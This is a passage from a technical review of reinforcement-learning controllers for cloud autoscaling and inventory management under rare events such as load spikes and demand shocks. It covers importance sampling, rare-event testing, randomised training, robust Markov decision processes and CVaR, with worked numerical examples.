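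With heavy tails, the learned autoscaler fell further behind both rules. Its deficit grew from 85.8 to 106.0 cost units against the simple threshold rule and from 31.6 to 52.4 against the Kubernetes-style rule. Heavy tails therefore raised the autoscaler's cost by about 20 units more than they raised either rule's. Because this result holds against both rules, it is better evidence of a weakness in the controller than the results with late measurements are of a strength.

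None of this shows how the controllers would handle a surge in arrivals. A surge of ordinary requests loads every replica at once, so the right response is to add replicas. Extra replicas can't speed up a single enormous job, which occupies one replica and delays whatever is queued behind it. A controller could therefore handle one of these situations well and the other badly.

Moving a policy to a different application is another kind of change. In *Can Reinforcement Learning be Generalized for Efficient Auto-Scaling in Containerized Clouds?*, Santos, Reppas and colleagues trained an autoscaling policy on a database with two components and ran it without retraining on an online shop with eleven. Their network applies the same formula to each component and adds the results, so it accepts any number of components. They report that the policy transferred well. This is useful to a company with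 many services, but a policy can transfer between applications without having been trained or tested on load spikes in either one.

### Stock control under trends, seasons and shocks

Researchers in stock control can compare learned controllers with stronger conventional methods, because mathematicians have studied the problem for more than a century. Barati and Hu (2026), in *gym-invmgmt*, tested learned and conventional methods on two simulated supply chains, a network of nine sites and a simple chain of five. Each run lasted 30 periods. In each period, the controller ordered goods along every link, and the goods arrived after a fixed delay.

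They scored each method by its profit as a percentage of what an *oracle*, a planner that knows all future demand, would earn. "Informed" versions of the methods received information about the expected demand pattern, while "blind" versions had to estimate it from past sales.

| Method | Informed? | Steady demand | Changing demand | Demand that falls after shortages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario-based planning | yes | 97% | 99% | 89% |
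| Scenario-based planning | no | 92% | 61% | 58% |
| Planning for average demand only | yes | 80% | 50% | 58% |
| Base-stock rule | yes | 88% | 67% | 71% |
| Base-stock rule | no | 84% | 50% | 55% |
| PPO with a transformer network | yes | 74% | 77% | 71% |
| PPO with a plain network | yes | 77% | 56% | 62% |
| Base-stock rule with a learned correction | yes | 87% | 68% | 73% |
| Imitation learning | no | 95% | 33% | 59% |

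Scenario-based planning involves no training. In each period, a program generates a set of possible demand paths, finds the orders that would earn the highest average profit across them, and places only the orders due in that period. A base-stock rule is much simpler and orders enough to bring stock up to a target level.

Under changing demand, informed scenario-based planning did far better than every other method, partly because it received the future path of average demand, including trends and shocks. Without that information, its score fell from 99% to 61%. A retailer has such information before a planned promotion but not before an unexpected rush.

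The rest comes from planning for a spread of outcomes. The third method in the table also received the average demand path, but it ordered as if demand would follow that path exactly, and it scored 50%. If a shop expects to sell 20 units and stocks 20, it runs short whenever demand exceeds 20, and in a long chain each shortage delays the next site.

The best reinforcement-learning policy, PPO with a transformer (a network that weighs the relations between the parts of its input), scored about the same on changing demand as on steady demand. This is largely because Barati and Hu drew a new demand profile at random for every training episode, so the policy had probably trained on the kinds of trends, seasons and shocks used in the test. The result shows that one policy can learn to handle several known patterns of demand, but it provides little evidence about how the policy would handle an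 unknown one.

Imitation learning trains a network to copy the decisions of an expert, in this case an optimizing planner. The trained network came close to the oracle when demand was steady but fell to 33% when demand changed. A network trained this way learns only from situations the expert reaches, so after a mistake the expert would have avoided, it has no example of how to recover.

A second imitation policy, trained only on steady demand, fell from 84% to 3%. Barati and Hu treat both results as evidence that imitation is sensitive to changes in demand. They may well be right, but the reinforcement-learning policies had trained on changing demand and the second imitation policy had not. Separating the effect of the method from that of the training data would require training both kinds of policy on the same range of demand.

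The learned correction combines a rule with learning. Its informed version scored 73.2% across all 22 scenarios, while an informed base-stock rule without learning scored 72.4%. The blind versions scored 58.0% and 58.4%, respectively. Learning appears to have added almost nothing to a sensible rule, although Barati and Hu do not present the two methods as a matched pair, and the underlying rules may differ in detail.

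The averages for changing demand combine ten scenarios. Four had a trend and a season, four added a sudden shock, and two replayed a stretch of unusually erratic Walmart sales. A controller could therefore score well on average but respond poorly to shocks. Barati and Hu also trained most learned policies only once for each supply chain, so a lucky or unlucky training run can distort the ranking. The informed version of SAC lost money on steady demand, scoring −13%, and the blind version did about 20 points better overall even though it had less information.

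In the last column of the table, demand depends on the controller's actions. Each period with a shortage cuts average demand by 10%, as disappointed customers go elsewhere, and each period without one restores only 1%. Recovering from one shortage therefore takes about eleven periods without another. If shortages occur in more than about 9% of periods, demand keeps falling. Learned policies did better here than blind planning but fell well short of informed planning. Recorded demand would be misleading here, because demand would have been different if the controller had ordered differently.

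Speed is the main practical argument for the learned policies. The transformer policy took 0.23 seconds for a 30-period run, compared with 7.7 seconds for informed planning. Either is fast enough for a single supply chain with daily orders, but the difference could determine which one a retailer chooses if it repeats the calculation for millions of products.

### Learned ordering on real grocery sales

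In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon tested a learned controller on about 33,000 series of weekly sales from Corporación Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador. The records run from 2013 to 2017 and contain sharp peaks at Christmas and after the earthquake of April 2016.

They replayed these records against each policy, treating demand as independent of the orders. Because they also knew exactly how an order changes the stock, they could calculate how a small change in each network weight would affect profit, instead of estimating it by trial and error as PPO does.

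They compared the policy with a common two-step method. First, a neural network forecasts the range of next week's demand. A formula then picks the stock level that balances the cost of running short against the cost of leftovers:

share of outcomes to cover = cost of a missed sale ÷ (cost of a missed sale + cost of a leftover unit)

If a missed sale costs $4 and a leftover unit $1, the shop should stock enough to meet demand in 80% of possible outcomes. Both methods learned from the same 84 weeks of data and received the number of weeks until Christmas.

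The learned policy earned 0.62% more than the two-step method over the 85 weeks before the earthquake and 0.85% more over the full 156 weeks. These averages imply an advantage of about 1.2% in the last 71 weeks, which began with the earthquake. The advantage persisted when demand became abnormal, although those weeks also included a lot of normal trading.

Most of the difference seems to come from Christmas. The two-step method looks only one week ahead, so it builds up stock for the peak without allowing for the drop that follows. The learned policy held less stock, particularly around Christmas, and still met 95.70% of demand before the earthquake, compared with 95.44% for the two-step method. A planner that looked several weeks ahead would have been a stronger baseline. The test was also easy because orders arrived immediately, so a shop that ran short during a surge could restock the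 following week.

### Events left out of training

In another experiment, Maggiar and colleagues came much closer to testing an unseen event. They trained policies on the first 42 weeks of 2013, which contain no Christmas, and gave them no information about the date. They then tested them on 30,000 products from January 2014 onwards, a period with three Christmases and the earthquake. Orders now took five weeks to arrive. To see how much luck affected the results, they trained 200 policies for each of five training-set sizes, from 100 to 10,000 products.

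In the plotted example of a policy trained on a large set of products, a demand spike emptied the shelves, the policy placed large orders, and stock returned to normal. But some policies trained on fewer products began to order without limit. With one trained on 1,000 products, purchases and stock both kept climbing after the earthquake.

The policy ordered too much because of the stock level rather than the surge in sales itself. For one product, stock normally stayed between 0 and 300 units, and the policy's orders were reasonable within that range. Above it, the network was extrapolating, and the policy kept buying even when stock was very high. The large orders placed after the earthquake pushed stock above the normal range, and each further order pushed it higher.

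Such failures were rare but enormous. Among the 200 policies trained on 1,000 products, the median reward was 2,198, but the average was about −735,000, a gap that a few policies, or even one, could have caused. With 10,000 products, the average rose to 2,232, close to the median of 2,240. Training on more data from ordinary weeks therefore reduced failures in unusual weeks, presumably because the data covered a wider range of stock levels.

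A base-stock rule with a fixed target cannot fail in this way. It orders the target minus the current stock, so each surplus unit reduces the next order by one until the order reaches zero. Maggiar and colleagues gave the network a softer version of this property. Inventory theory shows that, in their setting, an extra unit of stock should reduce the best order by somewhere between zero and one unit:

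−1 ≤ change in order ÷ change in stock ≤ 0

During training they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy broke this condition. With 1,000 training products, the median reward hardly changed, but very poor results were less common. The size of the improvement is uncertain because, at three training-set sizes, the average rewards reported for the penalised policies are identical to the median rewards reported for the unpenalised ones, which looks like a copying error. The penalty applies only to situations that arise in training, so it encourages sensible behaviour elsewhere but doesn't guarantee it.

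The condition can help with events absent from the training data because it doesn't rely on information about particular events, such as Christmas or earthquakes. An autoscaler could have a similar condition that, all else equal, more load should never lead to fewer replicas. Designers would still have to check that this holds for their system.

The test covered 30,000 products, but they all went through the same four major events, which is a small sample from which to predict the next one. Even a policy that handled 20 independent events without a failure, all left out of its training, could have a true failure rate as high as 14%, because a policy with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 20. This limit applies only if future events resemble those in the test. Researchers choose test events from those that somebody has recorded or imagined, and an event that nobody has imagined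 may not resemble them.

The earthquake replay also left out supply disruptions. The sales records preserved the surge in demand, but the simulated deliveries still arrived exactly five weeks after each order. A real earthquake can also block roads and damage warehouses, and a policy trained only with on-time deliveries would then have to handle unfamiliar demand and supply at once.

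## Can rare spikes be practised in simulation?

Engineers can simulate any spike they can describe, as often as they like. But a policy trained on constant spikes learns to keep far too much spare capacity, because spikes are much rarer in real use. Importance sampling corrects for this by making spikes more frequent in simulation and giving each occurrence proportionally less weight. The same technique speeds up testing, where ordinary simulation can take millions of runs to measure how often a policy fails.

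### Frequent spikes with small weights

Suppose a spike occurs at any given step with probability 0.001 and, to keep the sums short, lasts one step. An ordinary step costs 1 and a spike step costs 500, so the true average cost per step is

0.001 × 500 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.499

An engineer now raises the simulated probability to 0.2. Each step gets a weight, which is its true probability divided by its simulated probability:

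weight of a spike step = 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005

weight of an ordinary step = 0.999 ÷ 0.8 = 1.24875

The weighted average cost is

0.2 × 0.005 × 500 + 0.8 × 1.24875 × 1 = 0.5 + 0.999 = 1.499

The average has not changed, but 1,000 steps now contain about 200 spikes instead of one, so the estimate varies much less. In ordinary simulation, a batch of 1,000 steps gives an average cost of 1 if it contains no spikes and about 2 if it contains two. The standard error is 0.5, a third of the true average. Weighting reduces it to 0.016, or about 1%. Ordinary simulation would need nearly a million steps to reach the same precision.

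Simulating spikes too often can also make the estimate less precise. If 99% of simulated steps are spikes, each ordinary step carries a weight of 99.9, and the standard error climbs back to 0.31. The best simulated spike probability here is about one third, because spikes account for a third of the average cost. A spike step then contributes 500 × 0.003 = 1.5 and an ordinary step 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, so the estimate no longer depends on how many of each the batch contains. Engineers can't calculate this rate beforehand, since it depends on the average they want to measure, but an algorithm can approach it by adjusting the rate as it learns.

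### From measuring a policy to training one

Researchers had long used importance sampling to simulate queues, stock control and communication networks, and in 2008 Frank and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning. An earlier algorithm required full knowledge of the system and control over all its probabilities. Their method changes only how often the rare event occurs, so the rest of the simulator can be a black box.

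They first tried it on small random systems with an event probability of 0.001. They gave an ordinary learning method 2,300 steps for every step their algorithm simulated, enough for a 90% chance of at least one event, but the ordinary method still had larger errors. In a second test, the algorithm estimated the long-run value of a plan for a network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm settled on simulating a failure of each link every 54 days, 27 times the natural rate. Its estimates converged quickly, while ordinary learning took much longer to reach the same value.

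In both tests, the algorithm only evaluated a fixed policy. During training, the policy keeps changing, and so does the harm a rare event causes. FIRE, a method Siew and colleagues designed for services running near mobile users, deals with this harder case.

In FIRE, a state records where the user is, where the service runs, whether that server has failed and whether a backup exists. The rare-event states are those in which the server has failed. A failure carries a large penalty unless a backup is on a different server.

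FIRE builds on *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with one number, Q, for every combination of state and action. Q estimates the return that follows from taking that action in that state. After each step, the program moves Q a little towards what it has just observed:

Q ← Q + α × [w × (r + γ × best next Q) − Q]

In this update, r is the reward, γ discounts future rewards as before, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves Q. In ordinary Q-learning, the weight w is always 1. FIRE sets w to the importance-sampling weight, which is small for a step that leads to a failure and slightly or moderately above 1 for any other step.

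The algorithm also chooses how often to simulate failures:

simulated probability = |T| ÷ (|T| + |U|)

T is a running estimate of how much of a state's value comes from steps that lead to a failure, and U is the corresponding estimate for all other steps. The simulated probability starts at one half, and FIRE keeps it between a small number δ and 1 − δ so that both kinds of step keep occurring.

For example, suppose an ordinary step costs 10, a failure without a backup costs 4,000, and the true failure probability is 0.01. If we ignore later steps, failures contribute 0.01 × 4,000 = 40 to the expected cost and ordinary steps contribute 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so FIRE would simulate failures in about 80% of steps. Once the policy keeps a backup, a failure costs little more than an ordinary step, and the formula lowers the simulated probability back towards 0.01, or to δ if that is higher. The policy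 therefore gets most of its practice with failures while it still handles them badly.

Frequent failures matter because the table is large. With nine servers, it has 360 states and 90 actions, or 32,400 entries. If training visited all entries equally often, it would need 3.24 million steps at the natural failure rate to average one failure per entry, but only 64,800 if failures occurred in half of all steps.

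### What the convergence proof requires

Siew and colleagues prove that the table converges to the optimal policy for the true failure rate. The key step is that the simulated probability times the weight always equals the true probability, so the weighted update is on average the same as it would be in the real system, even as the simulated probability changes.

The proof requires that γ be below 1 and that the limits set by δ keep the weights from growing without bound. The learning rate must shrink over time, slowly enough that its sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. The system must also not contain separate groups of states in which it could stay forever, depending on where it started.

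Siew and colleagues report a single learning rate for each version in their experiments, such as 0.05 for the table. If that rate stayed constant, the experiments did not meet the third condition. The proof also covers only the table. For larger systems, they replace the table with a neural network, and the evidence that its training converges comes from experiments.

### FIRE's results

In the test with nine servers, a failure occurred with probability 0.01 and carried a penalty of 15,000. For one state, the learned Q-value was −15.1 with the backup on a different server and −75.2 without a backup. It was −81.2 with the backup on the same server as the service, where it takes up storage and gives no protection. The gap of 60 between the first two values is smaller than the average penalty of 150 (1% of 15,000), so the exact values may be off, but the ranking is right.

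Siew and colleagues then ran the finished policies with failures at their natural rate and compared FIRE with three ordinary Q-learning programs. The first had trained with failures at the natural rate and could place backups, the second had trained with the same failures but could not place backups, and the third had trained without failures and could not place backups. In their charts, FIRE had the lowest average cost and much lower costs during failures. The neural-network version of FIRE had higher costs than the others in normal operation because it stored and moved backups. In the version published in 2025, FIRE also beat a simple greedy method when failures occurred.

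These comparisons probably overstate FIRE's advantage. Siew and colleagues report that the competing programs learned policies little better than random and moved services around constantly. This was true even of the program trained without any failures, which should have learned when to move a service because nothing in its training was rare. It may have had too little training or poor settings, so some of FIRE's advantage may have nothing to do with failures.

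### From server failures to load spikes

None of this work involved load spikes, but much of the method carries over, with spare replicas taking the place of backups. FIRE assumes that the rare event is independent of the controller's actions, which fits load spikes better than server failures because customers cause most spikes whatever the controller does. Siew and colleagues list overload among the causes of server failures, and a controller can overload a server by placing too many services on it.

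The harder difference to handle is that a spike varies in height, speed and duration, while a server has either failed or not. Engineers would therefore raise the probability that a spike begins, take its shape from something like Bodík and colleagues' generator, and let it continue without further changes. Only the spike's first step then needs the small weight, because everything after it happens with its natural probability.

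When a learning method scores whole runs, the weights of all the steps multiply, so the combined weight can become extremely small or large. With a simulated spike probability of 0.2 per step, a typical run of 240 steps contains about 48 spikes and has a combined weight of around 10⁻⁹², so it contributes almost nothing. The rare run without a spike would have a weight above 10²³. FIRE avoids this problem by using only one step's weight in each update. A method that scores whole runs needs a smaller increase in spike probability, to perhaps one spike per run, which keeps most combined weights between 0.1 and 2.

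Practice can teach a policy how to respond once a spike has begun and how much spare capacity to hold beforehand. The response depends little on the spike's probability, since a service receiving 1,100 requests per second too many needs more replicas whether this happens daily or once a decade. But the right amount of spare capacity depends heavily on that probability. If an engineer simulated spikes with probability 0.2 and left out the weights, the average cost of spikes would appear to be 100 per step instead of 0.5, and the policy would learn to hold any reserve that cost less than 100 per step.

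### Less noise, but no more caution

A policy trained with importance weights still optimises the true average, and estimating that average more accurately can lead it to hold less in reserve. In the worked example, suppose spare replicas cost 0.6 per step and would prevent all losses from spikes. Those losses average only 0.5 per step, so the policy with the best average result runs without the replicas. However, 26% of ordinary batches of 1,000 steps contain two or more spikes, and a policy trained on one of those would wrongly add the replicas. Importance sampling corrects this error, which leaves the service unprotected against spikes.

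If the replicas cost 0.4 instead, buying them is right. The error is then the opposite one, because 37% of ordinary batches contain no spike, and training on those batches would teach the policy not to buy the replicas.

FIRE has a setting for how much risk each user accepts. It is the probability, at each step, that the action comes from a policy trained without failures. At zero, every action comes from the policy trained with importance sampling, so the setting can only make the controller less cautious than that policy. Designers who want more protection have to raise the penalty for a spike or change the objective, for example to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes.

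### How many test runs are enough?

Once a policy has finished training, its owner will want to know how often it fails, for instance how often a simulated day ends with a backlog of over 100,000 requests. In ordinary simulation, engineers run the simulator many times and count. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of runs this takes:

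runs needed = (1 − p) ÷ (p × e²)

Here p is the probability of failure and e is the standard error as a share of p. If p is 1 in 10,000 and e is 10%, the number of runs needed is 999,900, or about a million. About 100 of these would fail, and a count of 100 random events typically varies by about 10. If p is one in a billion, the same accuracy requires 100 billion runs.

Tests often end without any failure. If a policy's failure probability is about 3 ÷ n per run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is 5%, by the same formula as for missing every spike in training. After 1,000 clean runs, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the policy fails in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 clean runs. As in training, replays of one recorded spike don't count as separate runs.

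*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) tests a robot policy that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Ordinary simulation needs about 2,800 runs for each failure and 280,000 for a hundred. At that rate, 50 trials on a physical robot would have less than a 2% chance of including a failure. The paper uses importance sampling to choose the test scenarios and gives every scenario some chance of being chosen, so that no kind of failure is excluded.

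### Steering a test towards failures

Raising a single probability is enough when engineers know which event causes failures. But a policy may fail only after a particular sequence, such as a small rise in load, a pause long enough for the policy to remove replicas, and then a jump. Several methods search for such sequences automatically and use importance-sampling weights to estimate their probability.

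Accelerated Policy Evaluation, by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, hands the environment's random choices to a second program, the adversary. In a test of an autoscaler, these choices could be the changes in load. The policy under test stays fixed. The method estimates the chance of eventual failure from every state and adjusts the adversary with this rule:

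new probability of a choice = natural probability × (chance of failure after it ÷ chance of failure before it)

If the chance of failure is 1% now and a jump in load would raise it to 3%, the adversary picks that jump three times as often as it occurs naturally. The weights then correct for the extra jumps. Xu, Huang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge when the states and choices are few enough to list in a table.

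In a small grid world where the policy failed about 4 times in 1,000, the method converged after 552 runs, compared with 19,306 for ordinary simulation. Its runs were longer, so the reduction in simulated steps was smaller, about ninefold (8,884 against 78,300).

In a harder test, a car turned left across traffic, and only 1.7 of every million ordinary runs ended in a crash. After about 1,000 runs, the adversary was causing a crash in three quarters of runs. Xu, Huang and colleagues compare this with the 1.76 million ordinary runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Measuring the crash rate to within 10% would take about 59 million such runs.

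The accelerated estimate was much less accurate than that. Across five repetitions its typical error was 3.07 per million, nearly twice the crash rate, while always reporting zero would have given an error of only 1.70 per million. In a third test, landing a simulated spacecraft, failures were common enough to count directly, at 1.3 per 1,000, and ordinary simulation had a third of the method's error. The method is evidently good at finding rare crashes, but these results don't show that it can estimate their rate reliably.

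Corso and colleagues obtained better counts on a simpler problem. A controller had to balance a pendulum for 20 steps despite random pushes, and it failed in about 2.5 of every 100,000 runs. Their program starts by treating the worst few runs as failures, learns to produce more like them, and gradually tightens the definition until only true failures qualify. For an autoscaler, the program might search first for backlogs of 1,000 requests, then 10,000, then 100,000.

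In 50,000 runs, ordinary simulation would produce only one or two failures on average, and its average error was 99% of the true rate. The best version of the new method had an error of 11%. By the formula above, ordinary simulation would need a few million runs to match it. Corso and colleagues estimated the true rate from 5 million ordinary runs. Those runs contain only about 130 failures, so the estimate is itself uncertain by 9%, and the test could hardly have shown a smaller error.

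The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. When the random pushes could take any strength, a single search program usually found failures on only one side and estimated about half the true failure rate, with almost the same error every time. Training two programs together led each to cover a different side and cut the error from 51% to 10%. One method that Xu, Huang and colleagues used for comparison had a similar fault. It caused many crashes at the intersection but estimated their probability as practically zero, probably because it explored only some of the ways to crash.

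A steered test can therefore give consistent but falsely reassuring results. An autoscaler might fail under both sudden jumps and slow climbs in load, and a search that finds only the jumps will miss the climbs, however many jumps it produces. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this more likely because it tends to settle on the single most rewarding behaviour. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (Rose, Mair and Garrahan, 2020) showed that producing rare sequences in their proper proportions is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the natural probabilities. The penalty stops the search from favouring only one sequence.

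Both of Corso and colleagues' algorithms also failed in early trials with many random inputs at each step. Varying only the total load takes one random input per step, but a realistic data spike would require varying hundreds of request types separately, each with its own input.

The research closest to load spikes concerns queues. According to *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025), which studies how often response times exceed a limit, Parekh and Walrand were probably among the first to apply importance sampling to queues, in 1989. They changed the simulated probabilities by the same amount however full the queue was. Later researchers proved that this is inefficient for some pairs of queues where one feeds the next, and began varying the change with how full the queues are. Many web services are similar chains, in which a request passes through several programs before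 the customer gets an answer.

Other recent work looks for rare failures in the agent's own behaviour. Many learned policies choose actions at random, weighted by their scores, so a policy may occasionally remove replicas when it should add them, even under normal demand. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of such events by slightly altering a model's weights to make them more common. The paper tests this method on over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, in the settings where the estimates could best be checked, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary simulation for the same amount of computing. For an autoscaler, a simpler option is to make the finished policy always take its highest-scoring action.

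### What the simulator has to contain

Importance sampling can't account for events that the simulator can't generate. The simulated probability is the denominator of the weight, so it has to be above zero for everything that could cause a failure. An adversary has the same limit, because it can combine the simulator's elements in ways that nobody thought of but can't add new ones.

Engineers also have to estimate how often the event really happens. A shop that has had five large surges in five years can say with 95% confidence only that the long-run average is between about 0.3 and 2.3 a year. In the worked example, raising the spike probability from 0.001 to 0.003 would increase the savings from spare replicas to 1.5 per step, making them well worth a price of 0.6. To update test results for the new estimate, engineers can keep the same simulated steps and change the weights to 0.015 and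 1.24625. They have to retrain the policy, however, because the best amount of reserve is different.

A simulated spike may also not behave like a real one. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a simulator and the real world as two probability distributions, which is also the setup for importance sampling. In principle, weights could correct for the difference between them, but engineers would need to know the real probabilities, and if they did, they could put them in the simulator. In practice, they build more detailed simulators or vary the settings at random.

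The ten-replica service shows how much one wrong simulator setting can matter. Suppose a real surge hits many companies at once, they all order machines from the same cloud provider, and new replicas take three minutes to start instead of one. The backlog grows by 1,100 requests per second, so it reaches 1,100 × 180 = 198,000 requests before the first new replica is running. A simulator with a fixed start time of 60 seconds would give 66,000, however many times it was run.

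A very low measured failure rate can therefore be precise and still badly wrong. Suppose a steered test finds that a policy fails in one spike in a million, but one real spike in 1,000 is of a kind the simulator lacks. If the policy fails in half of those, its true failure rate is about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the measured rate.

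## Can a policy be trained for the worst case?

A designer who wants more protection than importance sampling gives can change the mix of demand in training or the objective. Randomised training changes the mix by training the policy on many patterns of demand. Robust methods change the objective to optimise for the worst model in a stated set, and methods based on conditional value at risk (CVaR) optimise for the worst outcomes of one model. All three can protect a service well against events that their simulator, set or data contain, but they do not train the policy to handle other events.

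### Training on randomly varied demand

Randomised training, also known as domain randomisation, draws new simulator settings for each episode. For an autoscaler these could be the average load, the size of its swings and the speed of a surge. Training then looks for the policy with the highest

E_φ[return of the policy when demand follows φ]

Here φ is one combination of settings, and the average runs over all combinations the designers allow. The simplest version draws each setting uniformly at random between two fixed limits. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this version to Sadeghi and Levine (2016) and Tobin and colleagues (2017), who worked on robots.

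Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management*, applied the idea to a shop that loses any sale it can't serve from stock. They varied average demand between 2 and 12 units per period, and the penalty for a missed sale between 2 and 100 times the cost of holding a unit for one period. Deliveries took up to ten periods, and demand could follow a cycle of up to seven. Their algorithm, Super-DCL, works as follows:

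1. Draw random settings and run the current policy for 100 periods, so that stock reaches a typical level.
2. From the current state, simulate up to 16 promising orders, looking 21 periods ahead, and record the cheapest.
3. Place that order, move to the next period and repeat. After 100 recorded orders, draw new settings.
4. After 5 million recorded orders, train a network to predict the recorded order from the stock and the settings.
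5. Start again with this network as the policy, for five rounds in total.

The network receives the demand settings as inputs, so it can order differently when average demand is 3 than when it is 11. A policy without this information has to find one response that suits every setting. This helps explain why, according to *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), randomisation tends to produce overly conservative policies when conditions vary widely.

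Temizöz and colleagues compared their policy with a capped base-stock rule, which limits the size of each order. They tuned the rule separately for every test case. The policy cost 0.5% to 0.9% less than the rule under steady demand and a little over 4% less under cyclic demand. On average, it cost only 0.2% more than policies trained individually for 35 of the cases.

A wider range made the policy worse under ordinary conditions. When Temizöz and colleagues raised the limits to an average demand of 25 and a penalty of 200, the policy's advantage on seven-period cycles fell from 4.4% to 1.9%. In cases where later orders could arrive before earlier ones, it became 1.5% more expensive than the rule. They expect more computing to recover some of this loss.

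### Searching for useful hard cases

Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *GENET*, found the same problem in controllers for computer networks. As they widened the range of training conditions, the learned controllers lost most of their advantage over rules, even when the tests came from the same range. Their remedy is a *curriculum*, a program that decides what the policy should practise next. It looks for conditions with a large value of

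gap = average reward of a rule − average reward of the policy

A large gap means a simple rule copes well with these conditions and the policy doesn't, so the policy could probably learn to do better there. In the earlier ten-replica example, load triples instantly. The gap would be near zero if both controllers added replicas as fast as the limit allows, because neither can avoid the backlog. The gap would be large for a jump where the rule reacts immediately and the policy waits four steps.

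GENET first trains the policy for ten rounds of updates. A search program then tries 15 combinations of settings, runs both controllers in ten simulated environments for each, and picks the combination with the largest gap between the controllers. From then on, 30% of training environments use that combination and 70% come from the previous mix. The cycle repeats until the program has added nine combinations. Only 4% of environments (0.7⁹) would then still come from the original range, although the paper puts the share at about 10%. With so few, the policy could forget ordinary conditions, but Xia and colleagues saw only a mild effect.

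In load balancing (choosing a server for each request), the curriculum improved performance by 15% over ordinary randomised training. The rule has to be sensible. When Xia and colleagues used a rule that sent requests to the busiest server, the policy soon beat it everywhere and the search found nothing useful.

### The worst model in a stated set

Randomised training still maximises an average, so a harsh pattern that makes up 1% of the range gets 1% of the weight. Robust methods drop the average over patterns. In stock control the idea goes back at least to Scarf's min–max model of 1958, which Barati and Hu describe as an early robust formulation. A robust Markov decision process extends it to a sequence of decisions:

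maximise over policies: the minimum, over all models P in the set U, of E_P[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The *uncertainty set* U is the collection of demand models that the designers want to guard against. For computing services, Khilji and colleagues describe it as a set of difficult load patterns, and they point out that the usual benchmarks contain only mild ones.

In an invented example, policy A costs 10 on an ordinary day and 500 on a day with a spike. Policy B keeps more in reserve and costs 15 and 100. Spikes fall on 1% of days, so the average costs are

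A: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 500 = 14.9

B: 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 100 = 15.85

Ordinary training would choose A. If the designers aren't sure of the 1% and allow any spike probability up to 5%, both policies do worst at 5%, where A costs 34.5 and B costs 19.25, so the robust choice is B.

When decisions follow one another, a program can find the best policy by working with one step at a time:

V(state) = max over actions of [min over P in U of E_P(r + γ × V(next state))]

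Robust value iteration starts with V at zero for every state and applies this formula repeatedly until the values settle. It takes the minimum separately at every step, which makes the policy more pessimistic. If the set allows demand 50% above forecast in any one hour, the policy also prepares for demand that high in every hour.

Larger systems need neural networks. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) trains one network to choose orders and another to estimate their worst-case value. One of its tests is a shop with room for ten units, where demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. The set contains every model within a certain *Wasserstein distance* of this one. That distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. With a distance of 0.5, the worst-case model could move 5% of the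 probability from a full shelf to an empty one (0.05 × 10), or half of the probability by one unit.

Adversarial training replaces the minimum with a second learning program. *Microservice Deployment in Space Computing Power Networks via Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for services that run on satellites. In each time slot an adversary adds tasks to the load, and its reward is the negative of the controller's:

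adversary's reward = −(sum of the controller's rewards in that time slot)

The controller then trains with PPO under the load the adversary made worse. *ASTRA*, an autoscaler that *HGraphScale* (2025) mentions, also uses adversarial training. Designers have to limit what the adversary can add, because an unlimited one would overwhelm every policy. The adversary learns by trial and error, so it can miss the worst case, as some of the steered tests described earlier did.

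Tests on stock control show that the performance of robust planning depends heavily on which demand distributions it guards against. *Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (2026) tests a robust planner that does not use reinforcement learning. It guards against a range of demand distributions but assumes that the latest demand is a good guide to the next. When demand kept its historical pattern, the robust planner's operating cost was 872.9, compared with 908.6 for a planner that treats each period's demand as independent. When the latest demand no longer helped predict the next, the robust planner's operating cost was 869.8, compared with 848.9 for the other planner. The range of distributions allowed for errors in how widely demand varies, but not for the loss of the link between one period's demand and the next.

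The shape of the set matters as well as its size. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) used data to learn which errors in the demand model raised costs, and shaped the set accordingly. Its controller's average cost was 50.8% lower than a conventional robust controller's. Demand in this test stayed between 1 and 10, with an average near 5, so the result shows how to reduce the cost of robust control but not how to survive a larger surge.

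### The worst outcomes of one model

CVaR is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. In the example, the worst 5% of days consists of the 1% with spikes and another 4% that are ordinary:

A: (1 × 500 + 4 × 10) ÷ 5 = 108

B: (1 × 100 + 4 × 15) ÷ 5 = 32

| Policy | Ordinary day | Spike day | Average | CVaR, worst 5% | Average and CVaR if the data hold no spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
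| A | 10 | 500 | 14.9 | 108 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 100 | 15.85 | 32 | 15 |

A has the lower average and B has by far the lower CVaR. But if the training data contain no spike, minimizing CVaR also selects A.

Algorithms can't easily sort all possible outcomes, so they often use an equivalent formula from *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a paper of 2000 that *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026) cites:

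CVaR = minimum over c of [c + E(max(cost − c, 0)) ÷ α]

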